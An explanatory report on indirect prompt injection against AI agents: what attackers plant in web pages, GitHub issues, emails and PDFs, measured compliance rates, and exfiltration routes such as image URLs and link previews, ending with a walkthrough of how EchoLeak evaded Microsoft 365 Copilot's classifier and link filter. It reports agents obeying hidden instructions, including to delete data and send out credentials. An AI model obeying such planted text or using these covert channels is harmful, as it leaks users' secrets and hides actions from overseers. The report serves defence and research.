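# What Third-Party Prompt Injection Attackers Want from AI Agents, and the Harms That Follow

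## How a planted instruction turns a motive into a harm

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by browsing, sending mail, running code or making payments. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions, called the payload, in a web page, email or file, and an agent that reads them while working for someone else may carry them out. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Such an attacker does not operate the agent either, and reaches it only through the content it reads.

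Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent more fully, as a system that perceives its environment, keeps state from turn to turn, plans, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. The ability to change its environment matters most for security. A chatbot without tools that falls for a payload gives a bad answer, but an agent can also act, within the limits of its permissions, meaning everything it is technically able to do or read on the user's behalf. Permissions often exceed what the user had in mind. For example, someone who connects an assistant to a mailbox for a morning digest may also have let it send mail. Chu adds that harm can come from combining actions that are each authorised. An agent allowed to search a mailbox and send messages could steal passwords by searching for them and sending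 them to a stranger.

### Why reading matter can take over a model

Most software keeps commands and data apart. A website that looks up a visitor's name in a database can send the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models offer no equivalent. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from all of it. If a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve the candidate, the model receives it in the same sequence as the recruiter's instruction to score the CV. The article calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" because an outsider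 can get it to use its privileges.

Developers use special markers to label which text comes from the user and which comes from a tool such as a browser, and they train models to obey user text and treat tool text only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well these labels work. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four models, using identical text under different labels so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they then put text written in the style of a user under the tool label, the classifiers still gave it an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, which suggests that the label did not determine how the models perceived it.

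The same paper links this confusion to actual hijacking. The researchers wrapped one fixed command, to upload a private file, in 212 different framings and planted it in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. The four models tested had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. The mechanism helps explain why filtering for known attack phrases works poorly.

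The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when most people pictured a user typing hostile text into a chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect injection, in which a third party plants the instructions. It sorted possible attacks by effect, including data theft, fraud, self-spreading messages and denial of service, and reported tests of many of them on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on mock applications the researchers built. In one test, a hidden payload told Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. The tester, playing a journalist, asked about the weather. The chatbot asked about work, then about pen names, and later offered a link with the name scrambled into its address, none of which the payload had specified. Because the researchers attacked only themselves and their mock systems,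 the paper showed that such attacks were possible, but not whether anyone was losing anything to them.

### Motive, objective and harm

The motive is what the attacker ultimately wants, such as money, intelligence or amusement. The objective is the action the attacker requests in the payload, and the harm is what somebody loses. People with different motives may plant the same instruction, such as one to delete all files. A vandal may plant it for fun, a site owner angry at scrapers (programs that copy sites in bulk) may plant it as a trap, and a researcher may plant it on a test page to see which agents obey. In all three cases, the harm is the same if an unprotected agent reads the page and wipes its user's disk.

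Such payloads exist on the public web. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found one page with little more than a request to delete the reader's database, and another with a command to wipe the file system and a demand to stop scraping. Google searched a web archive for planted instructions and also found file-deletion commands. It judged that most were experiments or pranks by individual site authors.

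That judgement is an inference, since a payload rarely includes its author's reasons. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, sorted payloads by the instructions in their text, with a residual category for those that were plainly meant to override the agent's task but showed no further purpose. Palo Alto Networks use the heading "attacker intent" in their own classification, but they rank what this report calls objectives, rating severity by what would happen if an agent obeyed. A bare request to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if its author was joking.

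Finding a planted instruction, seeing an agent obey it and identifying a victim who lost something are separate observations. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a case in which agents obeyed but no one lost anything: Claude and Codex, asked for worked answers to a five-question algebra quiz, also solved a sixth problem that the testers had hidden in the file. A case reported in TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* came closer to real damage. In a customer's downloads folder, the firm Forever Security found a live payload that told coding agents to install malware and send out login tokens. The firm later got both Codex and Claude Code to obey the file in its own tests, but says it stopped the attack on the customer's machine before any meaningful damage.

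### From placement to loss

For a payload to cost anyone anything, six things have to happen in order:

1. The attacker places the payload.
2. An agent reads it.
3. The model complies.
4. The agent holds the permission that the objective requires.
5. No confirmation step stops the action. (A confirmation step is a point at which a person must approve an action before the agent takes it.)
6. Someone loses something.

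Planting an instruction is easy because anyone can publish a page or send an email. Spam filters and site moderators can block some payloads, and others disappear as web pages change or go offline. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in early 2026, about a third of the payloads they had found in ordinary page elements a few months earlier were gone.

Whether an agent reads the payload depends on details of the software that processes the content. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, built a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, five of them invisible to a human visitor. The program that extracted the page's text dropped the two instructions in a code comment and an image description. The other four reached the model as ordinary page text, because the extractor ignored styling meant to hide text from people. Defenders can also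 remove instructions deliberately. Google runs classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove them before its Gemini assistant receives the content.

Compliance is the link that model developers work on hardest, through training and through reminders to stick to the user's task. The compliance rate is how often a model that reads a payload follows its instruction. Khodayari and colleagues measured it by giving 13 models web pages with real payloads and asking for a summary. The rate was 3.9% when the models received plain text and 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code, which shows where text is hidden. Some of that gap arose because the HTML inputs were too long for several models, which then produced nothing usable. In six cases a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

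Newer models do better against tougher attacks, though not uniformly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates of roughly 3% to 4% for instructions hidden in content that agents process. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts on a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The later figures do not refute that, because a test covers only the attacks its designers included.

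Permissions are easier to control than compliance because ordinary software can enforce them regardless of the model's output. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong hands. Removing either is enough to stop the attack. David C relays a simple rule for doing this: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more power over the mailbox than the stranger has, though this would also make the assistant less useful.

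Confirmation steps reduce some of the remaining risk. Gemini may ask the user before it deletes a calendar event. When ChatGPT detects that an action would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user the information and asks for approval or blocks the transfer. Asking for confirmation protects only users who read the request, and someone who approves forty harmless requests a day may well approve a harmful one.

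Even a completed action may do little harm. Backups can restore deleted files, banks reverse some payments, and a stolen access token is useless once its owner cancels it.

### Putting numbers on the chain

A short formula turns the chain into an estimate:

**expected loss = readings × compliance rate × share of complying agents that hold the permission × loss per success**

Suppose, using invented figures, that agents read a payload 100,000 times, the compliance rate is 1%, 2% of the complying agents hold the required permission, and each success costs a victim $200. The agents comply 1,000 times, 20 of those attacks succeed, and the expected loss is $4,000. The formula has no separate term for confirmation steps, so the example assumes there are none. If users rejected half of the confirmation requests, 10 attacks would succeed and the expected loss would be $2,000. These totals are victims'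 losses, which differ from the attacker's earnings.

The multiplication is exact only if each factor is measured among the cases that remain after the previous one. The third factor is the share of *complying* agents that have the permission, which hardly anyone can observe. The share of *all* agents that have the permission can replace it only if compliance and permissions are unrelated.

An agent's likelihood of complying is probably related to whether it holds the permission. Khodayari and colleagues found that small models complied with 8% of payloads in plain text, against 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. A small model that reads stripped-down pages may therefore be the most likely to comply and the least able to do damage. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 98,000 of the 100,000 readings come from summarisers without the permission, which comply 1% of the time, and 2,000 come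 from agents that hold it. If those agents comply 0.1% of the time, 2 attacks succeed and the loss is $400. If they comply 5% of the time, 100 attacks succeed and the loss is $20,000. In both cases, the overall compliance rate is about 1% and 2% of readings come from agents with the permission.

An agent's working environment also affects how vulnerable it is to attack. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026 and reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%. Independent attempts with a 17.8% chance each would have reached about 95% after only 15, so repeated attempts were evidently not independent. The attacks probably succeeded quickly in some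 test situations and hardly at all in others, in which case doubling the number of attempts will not always double the successes.

Whether a planted instruction works also depends on what the user asks the agent to do. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that used a planted email posing as a follow-up on staff restructuring. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails about a new employee process. That rate applies to one email paired with one request, so it can't be used to estimate how many people who read their mail with ChatGPT would be affected.

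### One payload, four agents

In a hypothetical attack, a prankster hides one sentence on a web page, asking any AI that reads it to delete everything it can reach. Four agents open the page while working. All four comply, and none has a confirmation step.

| Agent | Why it opens the page | What it can delete | What the user loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summariser | The user wants the gist | Nothing | At most a usable summary |
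| Mail assistant | An email links to it | Messages and calendar events | Correspondence, unless the mail service keeps deleted items |
| Coding agent | It is looking up documentation | Project files, and any database it has credentials for | An afternoon's work, or a company's customer records |
| Shopping agent | It is comparing prices | The basket, saved addresses, pending orders | Some time, and perhaps a discount that has expired |

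The prankster wanted a laugh in every case and wrote the same words for every reader, but the harm ranges from nothing to the loss of a business's records. The prankster did not choose the outcome and could not have predicted it from the payload. In the coding agent's row, the harm is a lost afternoon or a disaster depending on whether a developer left database credentials where the agent could use them. David C therefore advises designers to judge an agent by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to its tools. By that test, the summariser is safe even if it obeys every payload it meets, while the coding agent could be dangerous even if it obeys well under 1% of them.

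## What attackers have been found asking agents to do

Several research teams have searched for planted instructions, or payloads, and sorted them by what they are meant to make agents do. On the open web, more than half of the payloads in the largest collection are meant to make agents produce gibberish, and very few are meant to steal data. On GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it, hostile payloads are rarer, but almost half of them target passwords and access tokens. The teams counted payloads, and some also tested whether models follow them, but none set out to count victims.

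### The open web

The largest search, published by Khodayari and colleagues in April 2026, covered about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, including many variations on a command to ignore earlier instructions. Tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers checked the matches, labelling near-identical ones as a group. The reviewers threw out more than half, which left 12,075 payloads on 285 hosts. That is about ten payloads per million addresses, and one affected host in 87,000.

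The team also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find internet-connected machines by scanning numerical addresses. This added 3,312 payloads and brought the total to 15,387, on 2,042 hosts. The extra payloads widen the range of examples but can't be used to estimate how common payloads are, because the researchers requested only pages that matched their queries.

In 78% of cases, the payload was part of the site operator's own content, so the typical author is writing on their own site. Another 20% of payloads were in material that platforms host for others, such as job adverts, and only 1.4% were in comments and similar posts. About 87% of the payloads were invisible to human visitors. Many were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before the page.

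The table shows the objectives. A payload can have several labels, so the rows add up to 20,249, well above the number of payloads.

| Objective | Typical request | Payloads (share of 15,387) | Hosts (share of 2,042) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disruption | Output random numbers or endless repetition | 8,894 (58%) | 1,864 (91%) |
| Data protection | Do not reuse this content or train on it | 4,093 (27%) | 1,795 (88%) |
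| Bot identification | Include a telltale word in the reply | 3,096 (20%) | 245 (12%) |
| Generic override | Drop the task and do something else, for no stated purpose | 2,632 (17%) | 121 (6%) |
| Reputation manipulation | Praise, cite or recommend something | 1,521 (10%) | 139 (7%) |
| Data exfiltration | Reveal secrets or the operator's instructions | 13 (0.1%) | 10 (0.5%) |

Khodayari and colleagues call disruption offensive and data protection defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must fall in both categories, since one includes 1,864 hosts and the other 1,795. One payload contains a request for random numbers, followed by a statement that any company training a model on the site gives up its intellectual property. Its author was probably trying to keep scrapers away, and much of the "offensive" total may come from people with the same aim.

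The collection is also repetitive. Fifty-four templates (groups of payloads with nearly the same wording) cover 95% of cases. One template, an instruction for the model to return a fixed string indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total, almost always once per host. A thousand site owners may have copied the same idea, or one operator or piece of software may have put it on all those hosts.

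Google, which also reported in April 2026, searched later editions of Common Crawl for well-known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the apparent intent, and had people review the results. Most of what it found fell into six categories: harmless pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, promotion of a business, attempts to keep agents away, data theft, and destruction. One site tried to lure agents to a page that streams endless text. The attempts at data theft were few and crude, and Google concluded that attackers were not yet using the exfiltration techniques that security researchers published in 2025 on a large scale.

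Google also repeated its scan and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also does not say whether it adjusted for the size of the monthly archives, which varies between 2 and 3 billion pages.

In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks published percentages for what attackers asked for, based on records collected by its own security systems. Requests for irrelevant output were the most common at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2%. Attempts to get an automated moderator to approve bad content, such as a scam advert, made up 9.5% according to the company's text but 5.5% according to the description of its chart. The higher figure is probably right, because the chart's slices add up to 99.5% with it and 95.5% with the lower one. Promotion of malicious sites and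 attempts to keep AI systems out made up 8.1% each, and unauthorised payments made up 6.2%.

Palo Alto Networks does not publish the number of cases behind these percentages, or say whether it counted pages or payloads. The choice could matter, since one scam page contained 24 injection attempts.

### Pages that an agent actually opened

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, rather than an archive of the web, most of which agents may never visit. A classifier and a set of phrase rules picked out about 1.15 million candidates. After duplicates were removed, three language models each voted twice on whether a page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. At least four of the six votes were yes for 58,036 pages.

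These 58,036 pages are the best evidence so far that agents encounter payloads in ordinary use. The researchers don't report how many pages the agent read in total, so the count can't be converted to a rate. They also don't report what the agent did when it first encountered each payload. Models rather than people identified the pages, so some may be false positives.

### GitHub

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments for hidden text instead of particular phrases. GitHub does not display text marked as an HTML comment, but an agent that reads the raw version of an issue receives it.

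About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. The researchers used two language models in turn to narrow these down to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI agent. They then removed 7,890 that consisted entirely of text GitHub had copied in from a project's own template, reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand, and found 2,281 genuine cases. Two thirds of these were notes that projects had left for their own agents. Most of the rest were instructions about tone or format, or attempts to restrict what agents did. Only 43 were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items searched. The researchers found four more attacks in a separate search of two million README files, the introductory pages of projects.

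In 19 of the 43 attacks, the attacker tries to steal the agent's secrets, such as the access tokens it uses to change code. In another 16, the attacker tries to make the agent do an unrelated task, such as giving the attacker's own projects a star, GitHub's version of a "like". More than half of the attacks address a specific agent that the project runs, and nine name that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the project's configuration first. These shares are uncertain because the sample is small and one account posted the same bait in eleven of its own repositories.

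Even so, 44% is far higher than the 0.1% of web payloads that seek data. The most likely explanation is that agents on GitHub have more worth stealing. They commonly hold access tokens, some can run commands, and anyone with an account can put text in front of them by filing an issue. The tools that read web pages are mostly scrapers and summarisers, which may hold no secrets.

In the GitHub data, the rate of hidden text addressed to agents more than doubled between June and September 2026, from 7.0 to 15.4 cases per million new issues and pull requests. Most of the increase may not come from attackers, because the notes that projects leave for their own agents grew fivefold over the same four months.

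### The criminal market

Email is much harder to study from outside, but there are signs of how criminals want to use it. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 account of closed criminal forums, describes tools for sale that put payloads into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

Proofpoint's examples are all attempts at theft. One tool hides white text on a white background in an email, so that a mail assistant will read it but a person won't see it. A PDF that looks like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement contains an instruction to send every spreadsheet to an outside address, and the antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal did not flag it. A calendar invitation contains an instruction to upload financial data and then delete the instruction itself. The mail program adds the invitation to the victim's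 calendar automatically, so an assistant may summarise it before the victim clicks on anything.

An advert for a tool doesn't show that the tool works. Proofpoint finds it debatable whether an agent would process the text in one of the PDFs, given where it is placed. It also has not seen criminals use email payloads regularly or on a large scale, and speculates that they have little reason to switch while deceiving people still works so well.

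### Guessing the motive from the text

Khodayari and colleagues used software to group payloads with similar meanings, and two researchers then independently labeled each group with one or more purposes. They derived the categories from the data and checked random samples of each other's work. This is a sensible way to establish what a payload's writer requested, but not whether the writer was serious. For example, one of the 13 exfiltration cases instructs the model to email its prompt data together with a limerick about cheese.

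Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, presents ten sites that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for four phrases. He classifies one payload as an attempt to steal API keys, the passwords that programs use to access online services. But it also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", which in hacking competitions is the secret that players have to find. Whoever wrote the payload may have wanted only to stop players from getting an AI to solve the puzzle. Another payload, an instruction to refuse, appears under a label containing the words "AI funnies". Sewani suggests that the label is cover in case someone inspects the code, but the payload could also be a joke, as the label says.

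Researchers also disagree about what similar wording on several sites means. Sewani thinks it suggests organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition but say that their data do not show coordination. Copying would explain the repetition equally well, since people also copy good jokes and popular instructions for repelling scrapers from site to site. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

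Nakibly and Babo count a payload as an attack if it is meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. The same sentence can therefore be an attack or an ordinary setting. A project may tell its own agent to skip an issue, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking the project.

The payload alone is not enough to apply this definition. The language models in the GitHub study were given the hidden text and a few details about where it came from, and labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks. Human reviewers, who could also look at the project, its code and the author's history, agreed in only 32 cases. Of the other 987, 101 were notes that projects had written to their own agents in a commanding tone similar to that of an attack. The reviewers also found 11 attacks that the models had misclassified as attempts to influence what an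 agent writes. Other classifiers may do better or worse. The web scans also had human reviewers, but the author of a web page is often harder to identify than the GitHub account behind a piece of text.

Some payloads contain better evidence of motive, such as a working address for receiving stolen data or a wallet for receiving money. Whoever wrote them could at least profit from an agent that obeys. This evidence isn't conclusive, because security researchers also set up collection addresses to see whether an attack works. Nakibly and Babo counted such cases as attacks, since a real thief could use the same services.

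### How often models obey what is out there

In their summarising test, Khodayari and colleagues tried 100 payloads, each in four page formats, on the 13 models, for a total of 5,200 trials. Across all formats, small models (up to 8 billion parameters) complied in 50 of 1,200 trials (4.2%), compared with 0.6% for medium-sized models and 1.2% for large ones. Closed-source models complied in 5 of 800 trials (0.6%), but this group had only two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini.

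**These percentages show how often a payload changed a summary, not how often agents are compromised.** Printing nonsense counted as compliance, and no money or data could leave the test. Each distinct payload counted once, no matter how many sites it appeared on. Real agents also have their own instructions and safeguards, which could raise or lower the rate.

Chen and colleagues tested agents under more realistic conditions, giving them a sandbox with tools, files, messages and made-up private data. They ran 1,024 tasks on pages with payloads, most of them from the live web. The payloads, in their original wording, succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on which of seven models the agent used.

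The researchers then let an automated attacker rewrite each failed payload based on the agent's response, with up to 64 attempts per task. Success rose to 31% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five models. When the attacker wanted to change something in the sandbox and not just the answer, the rates were lower for Sonnet 5 (8%) and GPT-5.5 (29%). Payloads found in the wild therefore have low success rates largely because they are badly written. Someone who leaves a payload on a web page usually can't see how agents respond, but could test it on their own copy of an agent first.

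The GitHub attacks were better targeted but also mostly failed in tests. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing the HTML comments before the model read the text stopped all of them.

### Why the counts disagree

Palo Alto Networks classified 14.2% of its cases as data destruction. The closest category in Khodayari and colleagues' collection is computer commands, such as those that delete files, which make up 1.0% (157 payloads). Both teams studied web pages, but several differences in method could explain the gap.

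The results depend partly on the unit of counting. Data protection accounts for 27% of the payloads in the table above but 88% of the hosts, so counting sites would make it look about three times as common. Differences in units also complicate comparisons between studies. Nakibly and Babo put the rate on the open web at roughly 13 payloads per million pages, close to the 16 per million items they found on GitHub. But they divided all 15,387 payloads by the 1.2 billion Common Crawl addresses, even though about a fifth of the payloads came from Censys and Shodan. Counting only the payloads from Common Crawl gives a rate of about 10 per million pages.

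Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their payloads tell the model to abandon its task. The figure is high partly because they searched for phrases that do this. Their search could miss a payload that poses as a new company policy, and Chen and colleagues say they frequently saw fake policy updates and fake verification requests on live sites.

Phrase searches also pick up a lot of harmless text. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub posts for 3,721 phrases. After they removed output from AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of them were false alarms. Most of these were ordinary English or discussions of security.

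Researchers also differ on whom to count as an attacker. Palo Alto Networks includes attempts to keep AI systems out in the same chart as scams. Google separates such deterrence from its malicious categories, while Khodayari and colleagues can label one payload both offensive and defensive. A blogger trying to keep AI systems out could therefore be counted as an attacker, a defender or both.

Finally, the reports cover some of the same sites, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint both cite a page on perceptivepumpkin.com with a request for $5,000 from agents. Palo Alto Networks and Khodayari and colleagues both cite a request to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Nobody can work out the full overlap from the public data, because Khodayari and colleagues withhold site names to protect the owners.

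Google also searched the same archive as Khodayari and colleagues, only months apart, and payloads tend to stay online for a long time. Of the pages that had a payload in October 2025 and that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already had it in the earlier copy.

### What the searches miss

Common Crawl mostly leaves out social media and anything else behind a login. Google has said it will cover social media in a separate study. Web scans do not reach inboxes or private code repositories, and the GitHub census covers only public material. Khodayari and colleagues also missed payloads inside images, and their phrase list would miss most payloads not written in English.

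A site can also recognise a visiting agent and show it a payload that people and ordinary crawlers don't receive. An archive can't catch this, but Chen and colleagues' method can in principle, because they collected pages that an agent had read.

These gaps make some motives harder to observe than others. A prankster or a site owner trying to deter scrapers leaves a payload where any crawler can find it. A thief who wants one company's files is more likely to send an email, which only the recipient and the mail provider may see. The 13 exfiltration payloads found in the largest web search are therefore weak evidence of how often people attempt theft.

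Victims are even harder to count, because someone who loses money or files to hidden text may never connect the loss to a web page their agent read. When Palo Alto Networks reported a scam page written to fool automated advert reviewers, it knew of no confirmed case of this working on a reviewer in actual use. The closest thing to a record of payments by victims comes from SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, which describes a site with instructions for agents to make a small cryptocurrency payment. The security company Zscaler found that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount requested.

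## Stealing private data and credentials

Payloads designed to steal data are rare on the open web, but on GitHub almost half of the known attacks target passwords and access tokens. A thief earns nothing from a stolen customer list until someone buys it, whereas a stolen access token may let the thief collect that list, and much else, without further help from the agent.

### How stolen data becomes money

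A thief who steals a company's files can threaten to publish them unless the company pays. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) lists extortion as one use for a flaw that Ravia's team found in Microsoft's office assistant. Extortion only works if publication would hurt the victim, so a single routine spreadsheet is rarely enough. A thief who would rather not negotiate with the victim can sell the data to other criminals.

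Stolen data can also make a later fraud more convincing. An email thread about an unpaid invoice shows who owes money to whom, how much, and when it is due. A fraudster who has read it can write to the customer in the supplier's name, quote the right invoice number, and ask for payment to a new bank account.

All of these schemes take work, and each can fail. The company may refuse to pay, the buyer may doubt that the goods are genuine, and the customer may phone the supplier to check.

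Credentials, such as passwords, access tokens and API keys, are usually worth more to a thief than other private data. A thief can use a stolen key from their own computer, so the agent has to obey only once. After that, the thief's requests no longer pass through a model that could refuse them or a confirmation step that could interrupt them. The thief is also not limited to the agent's tools. A support agent might have a tool that looks up one customer at a time, while the key behind that tool can export the whole database. Closing the session or uninstalling the agent does not help, because the key works until it expires or someone cancels it.

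Suppose a company stores 40,000 customer files, and a payload leads to a theft 1% of the times an agent reads it. Stealing every file one at a time would take at least 4 million readings, while stealing a key to the storage would take about 100.

Private data often includes credentials, since people email each other passwords and websites email password-reset links. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (August 2026) mentions a new attack in which researchers got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak a password from a user's inbox.

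### Willison's three conditions

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", has described what an agent must have before a stranger can steal data through it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world, which serves as the outbound channel

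An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads content the attacker can write to, and has a way to send data out. Removing any one of these blocks the theft. For example, an attacker might email a user whose assistant summarises their messages, and include instructions to send every password in the mailbox to an outside address. If the mailbox contains only newsletters, there are no passwords to send. If the assistant reads only messages that the user wrote, the instructions never reach the model. If the assistant has no outbound channel, it may obey and print the passwords in its summary, but only the user will see them.

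These protections work even if the model follows every malicious instruction it reads. There is no such guarantee with a filter. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying new wordings.

Removing a condition is difficult, partly because users combine tools from different suppliers. Someone may connect an agent to their files, then to their email, and later to a web browser. Each connection looks reasonable, but together they meet every condition. A single tool can sometimes do the same. Willison cites a GitHub connector that could read private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and could publish proposed changes where an attacker would see them.

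Private data can also be hard to keep out of a chatbot's reach, because the conversation itself is private. A user who has connected no files or accounts may still have told the chatbot about an illness or a dispute at work.

The three conditions apply only to theft. An agent without an outbound channel can still delete a user's files. Meta's Rule of Two, a guideline for limiting what an agent may do in one session, covers harmful actions as well as leaks.

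### Outbound channels that nobody notices

An agent that can make web requests can leak data even if it cannot send email. A web address can contain extra text, and the server that receives the request can record the whole address. If an agent requests a page on the attacker's server and adds a password to the end of the address, the attacker can read the password in the server's log, even if the page does not exist.

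Images can make data theft easy to overlook. When a chatbot's answer includes an image stored elsewhere, the user's browser or app normally fetches it as soon as the answer appears. An attacker can inject instructions for the model to include an image whose address contains the stolen text. By the time the user sees a small picture or a broken-image symbol, the request for the image has already sent that text to the attacker.

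Whether this works depends on the program that displays the answer. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes a test in which the X app on iPhones loaded an image from an outside server and leaked the earlier conversation. Grok's web version did not have this flaw.

Link previews can leak data in a similar way. Many messaging programs fetch a linked page to show its title or picture under a message. If a link to the attacker's site contains stolen text, fetching the page sends that text to the attacker before anyone clicks. A link without a preview is less useful to the attacker because the user has to click it.

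An agent that can browse may open the attacker's address itself. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. The researchers hid malicious instructions in tiny type in an online software integration guide. The model collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, then used its browser to send them to a malicious site.

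The victim's employer may have no record that an agent sent out private data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages, put what it found in a web address, and visit that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it could be missing from the logs of the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it. The disclosure was not evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real victims.

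Credentials are short enough to fit through these narrow channels. A web address can usually hold a couple of thousand characters, which is enough for a key but not for a large document.

According to Willison, software makers promptly fixed almost all of the dozens of leaks he has collected, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. Blocking a route does not make the model less likely to follow the next injected instructions.

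### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of this kind is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the organisation's material for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. According to Ravia, it could search the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. The mailbox also contains emails from strangers, so a stranger's message could end up in the model's input beside a confidential report.

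Researchers at Aim Security, where Ravia worked, spent about three months studying how Copilot worked, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. In January 2025 they found that a single email could make it leak data. Their demonstration had to get past several protections:

1. Microsoft used a classifier to detect payloads in incoming content. The researchers wrote theirs as if it were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.
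2. Copilot had to retrieve the email. The researchers made it long and divided it into sections on common office topics, such as leave and the induction of new staff, so that it would match many different questions.
3. The payload asked Copilot to pick the most sensitive information in its input and put it in the address of an image. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
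4. The browser would load images only from a list of approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams preview service, which would fetch a page from any address it received. The browser therefore contacted Microsoft, and Microsoft's service passed the data on to the attacker's server.

The email also contained a request that Copilot not mention it, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect it.

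The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee does not have to click on anything. Goldman writes that Copilot scans emails in the background, but Ravia's account and the case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) both describe Copilot retrieving the email in response to the employee's question, so someone who never used Copilot would probably have been safe.

The same mechanism limited how much could leak at once. Ravia says the attack could expose anything in the model's input, including the conversation so far and any documents Copilot had fetched. An attacker would therefore have received only some of the material relevant to one question, not the company's whole archive, and would have had to wait for further questions to get more.

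Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April 2025, found related problems in May, and completed the repair on its own servers before the researchers published their work on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content, and that it reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Stripping links and images makes it harder for an attacker to get data out. Blocking outside messages keeps untrusted content away from Copilot, but also prevents Copilot from using those messages to answer questions.

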